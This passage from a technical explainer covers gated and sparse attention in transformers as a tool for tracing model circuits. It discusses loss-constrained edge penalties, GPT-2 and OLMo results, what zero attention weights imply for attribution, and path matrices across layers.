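If the third position in the original example, whose gate receives 2.4, draws $u = 0.05$, the noise is −2.94. The sum is −0.54, so the gate closes even though the odds were eleven to one in favor of opening. With $T = 1$, the smooth value is 0.37 and its slope is 0.23. Training uses the slope to estimate whether opening the gate would have lowered the loss, and adjusts the query and key accordingly. The estimate is approximate because the gradient is computed from the smooth function, while the output comes from the hard one.

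In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter language model without such a trick. A small separate network scored the positions, and each head kept the top 64 of 512. The hard selection passed no gradient back to the scoring network. The model reached a perplexity of 71.22 with this nominally learned selection and 71.24 with a random one.

### A penalty that depends on the loss

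The expected number of open gates in a layer is the sum of their probabilities of opening, $\mathbb{E}[|A_l|] = \sum \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, over all its heads and visible pairs of positions. For the four positions with lowered scores, it is about 1.99. Training penalises this expected number, so an edge with a weight of 0.027 adds as much to the penalty as one with a weight of 0.544 if their gates are equally likely to open. Making a weight smaller doesn't reduce the penalty unless its gate also becomes less likely to open.

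The penalty pushes hardest on undecided gates. Its slope with respect to $q_i \cdot k_j$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.018 at $p = 0.982$ and 0.0003 at $p = 0.9997$. An edge may therefore stay open for a long time partly because its score started high.

It is hard to choose a fixed strength for the penalty. Lei and colleagues found that too strong a penalty left their model with no connections at all. Both teams instead set a limit on the prediction error and remove as many edges as they can within it. For a language model, the error is the cross-entropy loss $CE$, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a target loss $\tau$, the problem is

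$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}[|A_l|] \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Let $N$ be the sum on the left, the expected number of open gates in the whole model. Training handles the constraint with a positive multiplier $\lambda$, which combines the two goals in one quantity:

$$J = N + \lambda\,(CE - \tau)$$

The procedure alternates between a step on $\theta$ that lowers $J$ and a step on $\lambda$ that raises it. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls, which gives the edge count more weight relative to the loss. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows, and the edge count gets less relative weight until the loss falls back to the target.

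Lei and colleagues divided $J$ by $\lambda$ to keep the loss values stable, which gives $(CE - \tau) + N/\lambda$. Each edge then adds a penalty of $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 10,000, for example, an edge would have to lower the loss by more than 0.0001 to outweigh this penalty. They also started $\lambda$ high so that their model learned to predict accurately before it lost many edges, and they smoothed the gap between loss and target with a moving average before each update.

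### Results on GPT-2, OLMo and Llama

Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each on a single H100 graphics chip:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Training text | OpenWebText | Dolma |
| Tokens per sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Weights trained | All | Added low-rank matrices |
| Steps | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
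| Batch size (both with 4 accumulation steps) | 256 | 16 |
| Learning rate, start to end | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate for $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training time | 7 days | 14 days |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

For OLMo they used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a smaller correction to each. They applied it to the MLPs as well as the attention layers, so in both runs the whole network could adapt to the loss of its edges. Barez and colleagues say the need for fine-tuning is the method's main limitation. Fine-tuning also means that a trace of the sparsified model describes circuits that overlap only partly with those of the original.

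GPT-2 keeps 0.22% of the edges, or roughly 660 of the 300,000 in a 64-token text, compared with about 170,000 for the entmax model in the previous section. At the same rate, the eight-token prompt about the opposite of "large" would keep 11 of its 5,184 edges, though short prompts may well keep a larger share.

The percentages look similar for OLMo, but the counts are much larger. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads, so a 512-token text has about 134 million edges, and 0.44% of them is about 590,000. That is too many for anyone to read, so an analyst still has to find the edges that matter for a particular answer, though Draye and colleagues report that the circuits for their test tasks also shrink greatly.

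The sparsified OLMo scored close to the original on a set of standard benchmarks. Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer texts with Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained a dense and a sparse version on five billion tokens, with 8,192 tokens of context. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges at a similar loss. It found a planted fact in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version, and retrieved a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.5%. These results are good evidence that a sparsified model can still look up a single item far back in the text, but neither task requires it to combine many items.

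The gates don't make the model faster, because softmax still needs every score. The team wrote a GPU program, modelled on FlashAttention-2, that computes the gates during the attention calculation. It runs slightly less efficiently than FlashAttention-2.

### Less attention to the first token

When a dense head has no relevant token to attend to, its weight often goes to the first token of the text by default. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) takes this idea from earlier research. As a result, a map of a dense model shows strong edges from the first token that may contribute little to the answer.

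A gated head can close all its gates instead of attending to the first token. Draye and colleagues measured the share of attention on the first token in 64-token passages from Wikipedia. In the dense GPT-2, this share rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparsified version, it is substantial only in the first three of the twelve layers and close to zero from the sixth onward. If they measured each share against the original total of one, part of the drop is due simply to having few edges, since every position then receives less weight. Still, the gates remove many of the most misleading edges from an attention map.

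### A model that adds two-digit numbers

The clearest example of a readable attention map comes from two small single-head transformers that Draye and colleagues trained only on two-digit addition. One used dense attention, and the other was trained with the edge penalty. Both predict the sums correctly. The dense model spreads information about each digit over all the positions, so its attention map shows little about how it adds. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends to the input digits in the same column in the first layer, and to the carry, if there is one, in the second.

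For 47 + 38 = 85, the tens digit of the answer depends on 4, 3 and the carry from 7 + 8. The sparse model would read the 4 and the 3 in the first layer and the carry in the second. For 41 + 38 = 79 there is no carry, so the edge in the second layer disappears.

However, a source token can affect the result even when its gate is shut, because the gate's probability depends on the source position's key. The model has to produce a tens digit of 7 for 41 + 38 and 8 for 47 + 38, although the tens digits being added are the same. If it reads only the 4 and the 3 for 41 + 38, only the closed gate can distinguish this sum from one with a carry. Changing the 1 to a 7 would change the tens digit of the answer, even though the map for 41 + 38 has no edge from the units column to that digit.

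The addition model also had an easier task than a sparsified language model. It learned one short algorithm and was trained with the penalty, whereas GPT-2 had already learned to predict text with dense attention when the penalty was added. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a language model trained with the penalty from the start would develop simpler circuits than one sparsified afterwards.

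### The case against top-k

Draye and colleagues considered top-k but rejected it, partly because $k$ is hard to choose and too low a value damages the model. That objection is fair, but their own method also requires choosing a target loss. The target is easier to choose because the dense model's loss is a natural starting point, and a single target applies to all the heads.

They think it matters more that top-k gives every head the same number of sources whatever the text. With gates, a head can read several positions at one point in the text and none at another. Ordinary top-k fixes the number for each head, but a variant could share one total among many heads and positions. Researchers already do something similar in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned concepts. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026)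 describes BatchTopK, which sets one limit for a whole batch of examples and lets the number of concepts vary between them, though researchers still have to choose the total in advance. A similar rule for attention could leave some heads with no source, provided it didn't rescale the remaining weights.

Draye and colleagues also say their models are sparser than top-1 attention would make them, but this depends on the length of the text. In a 64-token text, a reading position sees 32.5 positions on average. Keeping 0.22% of those leaves 0.07 edges per head, far below the one that top-1 keeps. The average is about 1.1 for OLMo at 512 tokens and about 16 for Llama at 8,192 tokens. At those lengths the gates keep more edges than top-1 would, and their advantage is that they can distribute the edges unevenly.

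In their experiments, dense models get much worse when each head keeps only its top $k$ weights, and they conclude that these models spread information over many edges. But they applied top-k without retraining the models, while the gated GPT-2 had a week of training to adapt. A fair comparison would give the top-k models the same amount of training, since training with top-k worked well in Zhao and colleagues' translation models.

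Other results suggest that large trained models still perform well under a fixed limit if it isn't too strict. Aquino-Michaels kept the 64 highest of 512 scores in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and its perplexity rose only from 11.52 to 11.57 without any retraining. In his 31-million-parameter model, the same rule raised perplexity from 37.3 to 46.0. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, turned dense language models into highly sparse ones within a hundred training steps, and found that only a small subset of heads needs to process the full length of a long text. A readable trace needs much greater sparsity than Aquino-Michaels used, since his limit kept 12.5% of positions.

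Gates therefore seem better for tracing, mainly because they allow a head to attend to no tokens and the number of edges to vary. The claim that top-k can't reach a similar loss with the same number of edges still needs to be tested with both methods given the same training.

### Choosing the target and watching the run

The loss target largely determines how sparse the model becomes. A loose target lets training remove edges that the model needs, which makes its predictions worse. If the target is too strict for the model to reach, $\lambda$ keeps growing and pruning stalls.

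The dense model's loss must be measured on the same kind of text, cut to the same length, because a model usually predicts worse with 63 earlier tokens than with a thousand. The first version of the paper set GPT-2's target at 3.2 and described this as the dense model's loss on the training set, while the current version lists 3.50. These losses correspond to perplexities of 24.5 and 33.1, so a trace from one run can't replace a trace from the other.

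The loss, the number of open edges and the penalty's strength are worth plotting together during training. In the OLMo run, the loss stayed at the target while the penalty slowly strengthened. At around 100,000 steps the loss spiked, the penalty weakened automatically and the model recovered. Because the penalty rises slowly, the final edge count may not be the lowest the model could reach with longer training.

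The gates should be hard during training if they will be hard during analysis. Aquino-Michaels trained a model with soft gates, which multiply the weights by numbers between 0 and 1, and then replaced them with a hard top-64 selection that he had trained to imitate the model's own highest scores. The imitation was accurate, but perplexity rose to 601.6, compared with 48.6 for the same procedure on an ordinary dense model. Draye and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using gates of exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model computes an output. For a repeatable trace, the analyst also has to fix the random draws that set the gates, for instance by opening every gate whose probability is above one half.

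Another of his experiments raises the question of whether learned gates select the right positions or the model adapts to whatever selection it gets. When he trained the small model and its soft gates together, learned gates reached a perplexity of 48.73 and fixed random gates 49.83, compared with 37.32 for the dense model. When he froze a trained dense model and trained only the gates, they reached 37.29, compared with 46.86 for random gates. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates shrank from 31.6 points to 6.9 when he allowed 8 of the 28 layers to adapt.

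Unlike these gates, GPT-2's use the attention layer's own queries and keys, start from a trained model and leave far fewer edges open. A random 0.22% of edges would rarely include the token a head needs, so random gates would probably do much worse here. One could test this by training a copy of the model with the same number of randomly placed open gates in each head, for the same number of steps. If its loss came close to the target, the learned edges would be weak evidence of which tokens the task requires.

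### What a matched loss can hide

The loss is an average over all predicted tokens, and most of them don't depend on any given skill. Suppose 1% of tokens require the model to look up a name from earlier in the text, and sparsification raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 3. The average rises by 0.02, which equals the gap between GPT-2's loss and its target. A model could therefore lose most of its ability to look up names and still meet the constraint.

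Extra training can also hide the damage from removing edges. During sparsification, GPT-2 trained on at least 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText in 64-token pieces, which may have improved its predictions on such pieces enough to offset some of the harm. It should therefore be compared with a dense GPT-2 given the same additional training. The Llama test includes a dense version trained this way, so it is more informative on this point than a comparison with an untouched model.

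Training on 64-token sequences also doesn't show how the model would use a longer text, and Draye and colleagues note that tasks requiring very dense or long-range attention still need study. Before relying on a trace, an analyst can compare the dense and sparsified models prompt by prompt on the task being studied, and separately check the loss on tokens that depend on distant or multiple sources.

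## What a zero attention weight rules out, and what it does not

An attention map shows the same zero whether sparsemax dropped a position or a gate closed on it. Either way, the head moves nothing from that position on this prompt. The position may still have influenced the head, depending on how the attention rule produces its zeros.

### Values and keys

For one reading position with final weights $w_m$, a small change to the value and key at an earlier position $j$ changes the head's weighted sum by

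$$d\left(\sum_m w_m v_m\right) = w_j\,dv_j + \left(\sum_m \frac{\partial w_m}{\partial s_j}\,v_m\right) ds_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$. If $w_j$ is zero, the first term disappears. The second term describes how the key at position $j$ changes the weights of all positions, and it can remain.

Kamath and colleagues changed a key without changing the value in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dense model from Anthropic. Their prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In a chosen set of heads, they removed the information that Sally is an aunt's name from the key at "Sally". The model then predicted generic aunt names. The heads could no longer use that information to find "Sally", although the name was still there to copy.

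### Zeros from sparsemax, entmax and top-k

Under sparsemax and entmax, changing any number of zero-weight positions' scores at once leaves every attention weight the same, as long as those scores stay below the threshold $\tau$. The weights $\max(0,\ (\alpha-1)s_j-\tau)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ must sum to one, and a position below the threshold adds exactly zero to that sum. The old $\tau$ therefore still makes the weights sum to one, and no other $\tau$ would, because the sum falls as $\tau$ rises.

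Deleting excluded positions doesn't change the output either, which is why Duarte and colleagues' method can skip them. The same is true of top-k if the head applies softmax only to the $k$ scores it keeps, since the excluded scores are then not in the formula. If a program computes softmax over all positions and deletes the small weights without rescaling the rest, the excluded scores still affect the result.

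The guarantee holds only while a position's score stays below the cut-off, and the score may be close to it. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, the third position's score is well below the cut-off under top-2 and sparsemax, but 1.5-entmax would give that position a nonzero weight if its score rose from 0.3 to just above 0.36 or so. An attention map shows the same zero in each case, so the distance to the cut-off is also worth recording, and it can be calculated from the score and cut-off that the head has already computed.

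Once a position's score rises above the cut-off, the other positions lose weight. Under sparsemax, raising the third score to 1.5 lowers the first position's weight from 0.75 to 0.667 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.167. Raising it to 3.0 gives the third position all the weight and reduces the other two to zero.

The cut-off also moves when the scores in the support change. If an analyst removes the second position from the example, sparsemax gives all the weight to the first position, but 1.5-entmax gives the third a weight of 0.020, and top-2 gives it 0.154. Under these last two rules, the third position's zero weight depended on the second position being present.

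Two practical details can weaken the guarantee. ASEntmax, the variant by Vasylenko and colleagues, rescales scores according to the length of the text. Small changes to an excluded token still have no effect, but deleting the token shortens the text and can change the scale. Also, some programs save time by not loading every position, so a zero may only mean that the program never loaded that position. In Duarte and colleagues' tests on texts of 16,000 tokens, a version that loaded a fixed 10% of the stored text missed an average of 23% of the positions in the support, while their adaptive version loaded about a third of the text and missed about 0.1%.

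### Zeros from gates after softmax

Because Draye and colleagues don't rescale the weights after gating, closed positions still count in the denominator. The weight of an open edge from position $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{open}} e^{s_m} + \sum_{\text{closed}} e^{s_m}}.$$

If the closed positions' scores rise, the open edge gets less weight even though no gate opens.

Suppose a head has one open edge with a score of 2 and 60 closed edges that all have the same score. The table shows what happens as the closed edges' score rises, using GPT-2's gates, which receive eight times the score.

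| Score of each closed position | Chance that a given gate opens | Chance that all 60 stay closed | Weight of the open edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.00001% | Over 99.99% | 0.476 |
| −1 | 0.03% | 98% | 0.251 |
| −0.5 | 1.8% | 34% | 0.169 |

The open edge loses almost two thirds of its weight between the first row and the last. With random gates, the last row is a slightly imperfect example, because about one of the 60 gates would open on average. The middle row avoids this problem almost entirely, and its weight is still nearly half lower than in the first row. If the analyst opens only gates with a probability above one half, all 60 stay closed in every row.

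The closed positions can only make the head's output larger or smaller. They change every open weight in the row by the same factor, so they can't change the ratio between two open weights or add content of their own. If every gate in the row is closed, the output is zero whatever the scores are. The sparsified GPT-2 keeps an average of 0.07 edges per head and reading position, so at least 93% of its rows have no open edge, and closed positions don't affect the output of those rows.

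The effect also has a limit if gates open only above a probability of one half, because a closed position then has a score of at most zero and adds at most 1 to the denominator. In the example, raising the score of a single closed position from −2 to 0 would lower the open weight only from 0.476 to 0.451. Raising all 60 to 0 would lower it to 0.110. An open edge with a score of 8 would keep at least 98% of the weight whatever the scores of the 60 closed positions. But with 8,000 closed positions, about as many as in the longest texts of the Llama test, its share could fall to 27%.

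The sum of the open weights shows how sensitive a row is to the scores of its closed positions. In the first row of the table it is 0.476, so the closed positions hold the other 0.524 of the original softmax weight. Raising all their scores by 0.1 would shrink the head's output by about 5%. If the open weights summed to 0.99, the same change would shrink it by only about 0.1%. An attention map that rescales the open weights to sum to one hides this sum.

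### Masking before normalising

Another design applies the gates to the exponentials before dividing by their sum. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, use it in networks that play simple video games. With $M_m$ for the gate at position $m$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{M_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_m M_m\,e^{s_m}}.$$

Closed positions now drop out of the denominator too, so as with entmax, a position's attention score has no effect on the other weights while its gate stays closed. The single open edge in the example would have a weight of 1 in all three rows.

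This design has two drawbacks. When every gate in a row is closed, the formula divides zero by zero, so the program needs a special rule for that case. And if only one edge is open, it gets the full weight, however poor the match.

Horsch and colleagues also compute the gates from a separate set of queries and keys. A closed position may therefore have a high attention score, and that score doesn't indicate how close the gate was to opening. In Draye and colleagues' method, the same score determines both the attention weight and the gate.

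Papers don't always distinguish masking before normalisation from masking after it. Horsch and colleagues attribute masking before normalisation to Lei and colleagues, but the 2024 version of SPARTAN has the gates only in the numerator and the full sum in the denominator. Draye and colleagues' equation has the same form, and their description of the GPU program matches it. They promise to release the code on publication, and anyone who uses it for a trace should check this step. A quick test is to add up the weights in each row with at least one open edge. If the sums are always one, the program masks before normalising, and if they vary below one, it masks afterwards.

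This difference matters for how Lei and colleagues interpret their gates. They say that one object directly affects another's next state exactly when at least one path of open gates connects them. They tested this by removing objects that had no true influence on the prediction and measuring how much the prediction error changed. In a simulation with balls, walls, ladders and cannons, a dense transformer's error changed by 138%. The gated model was much more stable, but its error still changed by 28.6% in one test environment. Some of this change may come from wrongly open gates, since the learned connections didn't fully match the true ones. But removing an object also removes its term from the denominator, which can change the prediction even if every gate is right.

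### How a position can matter by losing

The causal mask produces the strongest kind of zero, because no change to a later token can affect the reading position. A learned zero still depends on the position's key, because the head computes the weight by comparing its query with that key.

The excluded token can therefore be essential to the answer even though the head moves nothing from it. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it answered "B". They found that certain heads attend to the tokens of option B largely because the keys there contain a "correct answer" feature. (A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for a recognisable concept.) When they suppressed the feature at B and added it at one of the other options, the model's answer changed.

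In a sparse model with the same mechanism, options A and C might both get a weight of exactly zero. These heads would then have moved nothing from A, but the answer would still depend on what A contained. If the prompt had listed 1945 under A and 1776 under B, the model would have answered A.

A missing edge can also help decide the answer, as in the addition model. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color word to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries at the color word. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In a sparse version of the model, the second group might have no edge to "banana" when the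 color is right, and that missing edge would be part of the reason for the "Yes".

A token can also influence which positions a head selects without being a candidate itself. In the sparsified GPT-2's circuit for `The opposite of "large" is "`, the main edges run from "large" at position 5 to the last position. Draye and colleagues found that features for both "opposite" and "large" shape the keys of these edges, while features for the quotation mark shape the queries. An earlier layer moves information about "opposite" to position 5, so "opposite" can help direct the heads there without an edge of its own to the last position.

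An analyst can find out why a position lost. Kamath and colleagues write the vectors at the reading and source positions as sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, leaving aside a constant and a remainder that the features miss. Because the score is a product of the two vectors, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b$$

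For an excluded position, the large negative terms, or the absence of large positive ones, explain the low score. With Draye and colleagues' gates, the terms can fully explain a closed edge, since a gate's probability is above one half exactly when $q_i \cdot k_j$ is above zero, regardless of the other positions' scores. Under entmax or top-k, the cut-off depends on the competing positions, so the explanation must also cover why they scored higher. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem for softmax. Their method lists the negative terms at every position, but someone still has to search by hand for the ones that mattered.

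Checking every excluded position this way is impractical, so it makes sense to start with near misses that a small change would bring in, such as positions just below the entmax threshold or gates whose input is only slightly negative. This can miss a token such as "1776" in the multiple-choice example. Its key may be far below the cut-off, but the key would change a great deal if another date replaced the token.

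### Attribution with the attention weights held fixed

Attribution methods assign each component of a model a share of the effect that one internal feature has on another. Many of them hold the attention weights fixed while they do this. Draye and colleagues follow this convention in their study of GPT-2. They run the model on a prompt, then treat its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP nonlinearities as constants. What remains is linear, so the influence of a source feature on a target feature is a single product,

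$$\text{influence} = f\,J\,g.$$

Here $f$ is the direction in which the source feature writes, $g$ is the direction that the target feature responds to, and the matrix $J$ describes how a change at the source travels through the fixed network to the target. To find the share that passes through one attention edge $h$, they block that edge, which gives a new matrix $J_h$, and subtract:

$$\text{share of } h = f\,J\,g - f\,J_h\,g$$

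An edge from position $j$ to position $i$ enters $J$ only through its weight times $W_O W_V$. If the gate is closed on a prompt, that product is zero, so the edge contributes exactly zero to $J$ for every pair of features, and blocking it changes nothing. Draye and colleagues' program skips the closed edges, which cuts the calculation for one prompt from several hours to several minutes.

The zero therefore follows from the convention and isn't evidence that the closed position had no influence. Because the method holds the weights fixed, it leaves out the second term of the formula at the start of this section, which for a gated head includes the closed position's effect on the denominator. In the 60-position example, raising all the closed scores by 0.1 would shrink the head's output by 5%, but the method would still assign every closed edge a share of zero. The method also can't show that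 a gate would open if the token were different.

For sparsemax, entmax and renormalised top-k, the convention is accurate for small changes to an excluded position, because the other weights don't change until that position's score reaches the cut-off. It is less accurate for positions inside the support, because changing their keys changes the weights.

The convention lets the contributions of separate routes add up, but it can change the results. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of the heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

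Letting gradients flow through the attention weights only partly solves the problem. A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, which almost never open a gate or move a position across a threshold. The smooth gradient used to train the gates can also mislead, because it may indicate an effect where the actual gate would stay closed. To measure influence through selection, the analyst has to change the token or its key by a realistic amount and recompute the head's weights.

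The table lists what follows from a zero weight in one head on one prompt. It leaves aside influence that travels through other positions.

| Rule | Does the head move the position's value? | Effect of its attention score while the weight stays zero | Effect if the position becomes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, entmax, renormalised top-k | No | None | It takes weight from other positions and may push them out |
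| Gates after softmax | No | All open weights grow or shrink by the same factor | A new edge appears, and opening it does not change the other weights |
| Gates before normalising | No | None | A new edge appears and takes weight from the other open edges |
| Causal mask | No | None | Cannot happen |

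## Following a token's influence through several layers

When the sparse addition model adds 47 and 38, its second layer reads the carry from a position that already holds information about both the 7 and the 8. Tracing only the second layer leads back to that position. To reach the 7 and the 8, the analyst also has to follow the first layer's edges.

A path is a chain of steps, one per layer. In each step, information either moves along an attention edge or stays at its position through the residual stream, which carries every vector forward. Lei and colleagues count these paths in SPARTAN, the model of moving objects that the GPT-2 gates come from.

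### The path matrix

For each layer $l$, let $A^l$ be the table of gates, with a row for every reading position and a column for every source position. Adding the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, accounts for the residual connection. The path matrix is the product over all $L$ layers:

$$\bar{A} = (A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I)$$

The entry $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of paths from token $j$ to position $i$.

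Take three tokens, two layers and only two edges. In layer 1, position 2 reads token 1. In layer 2, position 3 reads position 2. With layer 2 on the left, the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry is 1, so token 1 has one path to position 3, although neither layer has an edge between them.

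The order of the layers matters. Suppose position 3 reads position 2 in layer 1, and position 2 reads token 1 in layer 2. Position 2 then gets token 1's information too late to pass it to position 3, so the bottom-left entry is 0. A program that multiplies the same tables in the wrong order will report the wrong paths.

Every layer, including the first, also needs its identity matrix. The recursion that Horsch and colleagues published for their game-playing network starts from the first layer's gates alone so, taken literally, it misses any token that no position reads until the second layer.

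SPARTAN's formula has one table per layer, while GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer. An analyst can add the heads' tables together, which counts a separate path for each head, or enter a 1 wherever at least one head has an edge. The second option is enough to find which tokens have a path at all.

To explain a single prediction, only the last row of the path matrix is needed, and a backward search finds its non-zero entries without any multiplication:

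1. Start with the last position, where the model makes its prediction.
2. In the last layer, add every position that it reads.
3. In the layer before, add every position that any member of the set reads.
4. Repeat until the first layer. The set now contains every token with a path to the prediction.

The search also shows which edges can be left out. In the last layer, for example, an edge into any other position can't affect this prediction.

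A token outside the set may still have influenced where a head read, as in the previous section. Including that influence would mean treating every visible position as a possible source in every layer, which would make the path matrix as full as a dense model's. A zero in the path matrix therefore means only that heads moved no information from that token to that position, given the gates on this prompt.

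### Paths are not amounts

An entry of 5 doesn't mean that a token had five times as much influence as a token with an entry of 1. If every visible edge in the three-token example were open, including each position's edge to itself, token 1 would have five paths to position 3. One goes through position 2. The other four use the direct edge from token 1 to position 3 in one of the two layers, and pass through the other layer by either the residual connection or a position's edge to itself.

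A path's contribution depends on the attention weights, value vectors, output matrices and MLPs along it. One path may contribute almost everything, and two others may cancel each other out.

The count also doesn't distinguish between information that a head copied and information that helped determine where it read. Suppose a text mentions "Sally Smith" and later breaks off after another "Sally". Elhage and colleagues describe a common mechanism for such cases, the induction head. An early head records at the position of "Smith" that the preceding word was "Sally". At the second "Sally", a later head uses that record to find the position and copies "Smith". The path matrix contains a path from the first "Sally" through "Smith" to the last position. The first "Sally" only helped the later head find the right position, but the path would look the same if the head had copied "Sally" as well.

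Attention rollout is an older method that does attach amounts to paths. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in 2020, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It multiplies attention weights instead of gates. In its usual form, it averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one table $W^l$ and assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute half each:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}W^{L}+\tfrac{1}{2}I\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac{1}{2}W^{1}+\tfrac{1}{2}I\right)$$

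Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention weight on token 1 and 0.2 on itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 puts 0.6 on position 2 and 0.4 on itself. If the residual connection is given half the weight in each layer, the step from token 1 to position 2 has weight 0.4 and the step from position 2 to position 3 has weight 0.3. Token 1's influence on position 3 after both layers is therefore $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, compared with 0.18 for token 2 and 0.70 for token 3.

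These numbers sum to one, but treating them as shares of the answer relies on assumptions that may be false. If the value vector that position 2 reads is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to that position, yet token 1 still gets 0.12. The even split between attention and the residual connection is a convention that ignores the lengths of the two vectors. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs, and since it never produces a negative number, it can't show that two paths cancel.

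Rollout gives every visible token a positive score in a dense model. In a sparse model, it gives zero exactly where the path matrix does, because a product of positive weights is positive. Rollout therefore adds only a rather unreliable estimate of the size of each token's influence.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses transformers to recover causal relations from data. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation rather than raw attention weights because deep layers mix tokens heavily. This method starts from the output and distributes its score backward through attention and MLPs, keeping the total constant at each step. The result is a calculated attribution that only an intervention can test.

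### How fast the number of reachable tokens grows

If each of a layer's 12 heads reads one source, a position can hold information from up to 13 positions after one layer, its own and 12 others. The maximum is 13 × 13 = 169 after two layers and 2,197 after three, which is more than the 1,024 tokens GPT-2 can take in. Even with a single head per layer, the maximum doubles with each layer and reaches 4,096 after twelve. One source per head makes each layer's map easy to read, but it puts almost no limit on which tokens an answer could depend on.

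The sparsified GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues keeps far fewer edges than that. A 64-token text has 2,080 visible pairs of positions, and keeping 0.22% of them leaves about 4.6 edges per head. With 12 heads per layer, this averages 0.86 edges per position per layer. However, their formula for the number of edges sums over all pairs $i, j$, with no explicit causal mask. If the percentage refers to all 4,096 pairs, the counts are about twice as high.

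The number of paths is much more sensitive to this difference. Suppose the edges fell at random among the visible pairs, with $q$ open edges per pair on average in each layer, all heads together. The expected number of paths to the last position would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,q^k\binom{63+k}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of attention edges in a path. The first binomial counts the ways to choose the layers in which the information moves, and the second counts the ways to choose the positions it moves between.

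| 0.22% of | Edges per head | Edges per position per layer | $q$ | Expected paths to the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,080 visible pairs | 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.026 | About 640 |
| All 4,096 pairs | 9.0 | 1.7 | 0.052 | About 11,000 |

A dense GPT-2, in which $q$ is 12, has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ paths to the same position. Even 640 paths, though far fewer, would probably connect most of the 64 tokens to the prediction. A model can therefore have less than one edge per position in each layer and still use nearly the whole prompt.

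Trained edges aren't random, so the real number of sources may be much smaller. In the circuit for `The opposite of "large" is "`, Draye and colleagues found that the same five late edges account for 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to "small". All five run from position 5 to position 8, so they add five paths but only one source position. The average number of edges doesn't determine how many sources a prompt has, so an analyst has to run the backward search on each prompt.

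### Penalising paths or edges

SPARTAN's training penalises the sum of all entries in the path matrix, whereas the sparsified GPT-2's training penalises the number of edges in each layer. The two penalties can favour opposite layouts. If five positions need information from the same ten tokens, each could read all ten directly, or another position could collect the information first and the five could read that one.

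| Layout | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions each read ten tokens directly | 50 | 50 |
| One position collects from ten tokens, and five positions read it | 15 | 65 |

(The path counts leave out tokens that stay in place. The second layout has ten paths to the collecting position, fifty that continue to the five readers, and five that start at the collecting position's own token.)

The edge penalty strongly favors the second layout, while the path penalty favors the first. The first is much better for tracing because every edge leads straight back to a token. In the second, each reader has one edge, but it leads to a vector that mixes information from up to eleven tokens. An edge penalty may therefore make each layer's map sparser while making it harder to tell where the information came from.

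How far this happens in GPT-2 is an open question. A single vector may not be able to hold all the information used by the positions that attend to it. If it can't, collecting the information there would raise the loss, and training would keep more direct edges. One could measure the effect by training two copies of a model to the same loss, one with each penalty, and comparing how many tokens have a path to the prediction.

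The difference also shows in what a single edge costs. Under an edge penalty, every open edge costs the same. Under a path penalty, opening an edge from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $l$ adds

$$(\text{paths into } j \text{ before layer } l) \times (\text{paths out of } i \text{ after layer } l)$$

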